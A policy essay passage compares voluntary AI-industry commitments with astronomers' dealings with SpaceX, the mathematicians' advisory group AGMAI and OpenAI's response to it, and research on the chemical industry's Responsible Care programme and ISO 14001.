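Astronomers belong to one organised profession. The American Astronomical Society was talking to SpaceX two weeks after the first launch, and within about a year astronomers had agreed on a number to ask for. AI affects nearly everyone, and no society can negotiate for them all or reduce their concerns to one figure. A private agreement on AI is therefore harder to reach. It is also less legitimate, because whoever signs it gives something away on behalf of people who had no part in the talks.

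Legislation is easier for AI than for satellite brightness, because politicians have more reason to act on a problem that worries most of their voters than on one that worries astronomers. California passed its AI law about two years after the White House commitments. Seven years after the first Starlink launch, no US law limits a satellite's brightness.

The leading US AI labs face closer competition than SpaceX did when it first experimented with darker satellites. SpaceX had no rival close behind, while the labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that slows down alone may lose its lead. That risk makes a lab less likely to agree to slow down, because in the model of why firms sign, a firm accepts measures only if they would hurt it less than refusing would.

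Suppose a safeguard costs a lab 10 to build, and the lab loses another 10 in business if its rivals don't adopt it too. A law for every lab would slow the rivals as well, so the lab would pay only 10. Even if the law were certain to come, a lab with no reputation at stake would refuse to act first, because acting alone would cost it 20. It could still sincerely support the law. This is roughly Anthropic's position on waiting before it uses a new model for capabilities research. An insincere lab could take the same position if it expected no law to pass.

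Close competition is therefore a reason to favour rules or joint commitments over promises that one lab makes alone. It can also help safety when customers and staff prefer a more careful lab, but Anthropic's withdrawal suggests that this pressure was weaker than the pressure to keep up with competitors.

### What the mathematicians asked for and got

Mathematicians are the nearest AI counterpart to the astronomers, a small, organised profession whose work a few companies have disrupted without asking them. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) set out what the profession wanted before the dispute became acute in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Sixteen people drafted it after a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Alper and colleagues asked researchers to disclose their use of AI, governments to regulate the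 industry, and companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another, such as proper credit for earlier work. They noted that their profession has a recognised voice in public policy but "no comparable role" in corporate decisions.

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a joint declaration about a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration said that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that companies were rushing to announce solutions without properly explaining them or crediting earlier work. It called for urgent action but did not propose a rule, so it was closer to the astronomers' first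 protests of 2019 than to the brightness limit of 2020.

OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They persuaded it to accept an independent group instead, according to the group's own website (AGMAI, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). Its nine members are unpaid, will advise any AI company and publish their recommendations, but they have no power over what a company does. Before the group gave any advice, OpenAI ruled out the largest question by saying that the group would not advise it on the pace of its internal progress in mathematics, as Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики*.

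One of the nine, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, defended taking part much as Hall had defended talking to SpaceX. He accepted in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) that the labs could ignore the group or use it for publicity, but he thought refusing to talk would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out of touch and would weaken their right to complain. Another mathematician, Jerome Buzzi, replied that companies could easily have hired academics if they had wanted to meet academic standards.

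AGMAI collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. It first asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The rest of the advice covers how to release results if the labs continue. For each result, a lab should publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also cite related work and write up the proof so that mathematicians can follow it. These are mostly promises of result that outsiders could check, which makes them more precise than many of the labs' safety commitments.

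A week later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a Chinese news report. The table compares some of the group's requests with what OpenAI did in October.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, and obtained another major proof on 18 October |
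| Say how many problems the models tried | About 4,000 for the first release |
| Put proofs into a form that a computer can check, as far as possible | Done for about 42% of the main results in the first release |
| Use an independent scholarly repository | Used GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| Fund human understanding through an existing non-profit | Pledged $5 million, which the Simons Foundation manages |
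| Let mathematicians lead the work of understanding | Asked outside experts to organise it for later results |

The money is part of a $15 million effort that the Simons Foundation (2026) announced on 15 October with OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's $5 million share includes computing and access to its models as well as cash. EconoTimes counted 719 remaining manuscripts in *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), so the whole $15 million would come to about $21,000 for each. That could pay for useful workshops, but the sum is fixed even if the number of manuscripts grows. AGMAI had asked for support that depends on the importance and complexity of what a lab releases. The satellite brightness limit has no such link to scale.

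On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and changed how it released them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study them. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that the experts advised OpenAI to publish the mathematical proof directly. Three specialists would lead the work on the computer science result, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how long certain problems take to solve, and two of the specialists had helped to formulate it.

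OpenAI therefore accepted advice about how to publish but rejected the request to stop. The satellite operators had similarly agreed to aim for fainter satellites but kept launching more. The advice about publishing also applies to each result separately, so a lab could follow all of it and still produce papers faster than anyone can read them. The advice does not bind OpenAI, which wrote that its release process "continues to evolve".

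Some mathematicians concluded that cooperation had failed. On 7 October the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central request and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM, *Statements*, 2026). A boycott could do more here than in astronomy, because OpenAI needs experts to make sense of its proofs, while Starlink works without astronomers. But a company needs only a few willing experts for each result, and OpenAI found them within three weeks. According to Capucci (2026), a mathematician who welcomed the advice, AGMAI also said that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models. That access would give OpenAI less control over who works on its results.

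Other researchers doubt that the harm is as great as the medallists fear. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. They already accept proofs thousands of pages long that no one person can fully absorb. He may be right about the long run, but he also expects that interpreting what an AI system produces may take many mathematicians, which is a reason for the labs to help pay for that work.

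### Two older voluntary schemes

Chemical companies tried to regulate themselves long before satellite operators did. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that its members had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside audits and no real penalty for members that did little.

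Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US register of toxic emissions to follow about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting chemicals by toxicity and comparing each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that weak performers could join and benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

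Members and non-members may have differed in ways the study could not measure. But in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used different methods and reached a similar result. They estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. Members of an AI industry association scored much better than other companies on the White House commitments, which seems to point the other way. However, those scores came from companies' own documents, whereas King and Lenox measured pollution.

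ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, did better. An outside auditor has to certify that a company has a working system for managing its emissions, and the company can lose the certificate, though the standard does not limit emissions. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities large enough to fall under the strictest part of the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after the researchers accounted for past emissions and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join.

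The outside audit is the most obvious difference between the two schemes, but the studies covered different industries and years, so they cannot prove that the audit caused the gap. Both schemes operated on top of binding pollution laws, so the laws alone do not explain it. The result is mildly encouraging for the White House accord, which requires an external auditor. ISO 14001 auditors usually report in private too, but customers can see from the certificate whether a company passed, and the accord contains nothing similar.

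### The case for voluntary deals

Voluntary deals are fast. AGMAI published its advice eight days after OpenAI announced the group. The White House commitments came almost two and a half years before California's AI law took effect. A modest promise made early may prevent more harm than a strict law that takes effect after thousands of satellites are in orbit or several generations of models are in use.

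Voluntary deals also let both sides learn what is possible. In 2019 a legislator could not have written a sensible brightness limit, because astronomers and SpaceX engineers had not yet worked one out. A company facing an immediate legal penalty might have shared less data, because the data could have become evidence against it. AI labs likewise had to find out which tests reveal dangerous abilities before anyone could require those tests.

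Lawmakers can then use the results. France has put the magnitude 7 limit into its space law, and the labs' safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is the strongest argument for voluntary deals, because lawmakers can still use what they learned from a promise after the company withdraws it.

The argument is weaker once both sides know what works, because a deal can still keep its weak wording, as the NSF's altitude clauses did. A voluntary deal can also delay the law it was meant to prepare for. SpaceX's promises helped it avoid an environmental review. More than three years after the AI labs made their first commitments, the federal government has followed them with another set of promises.
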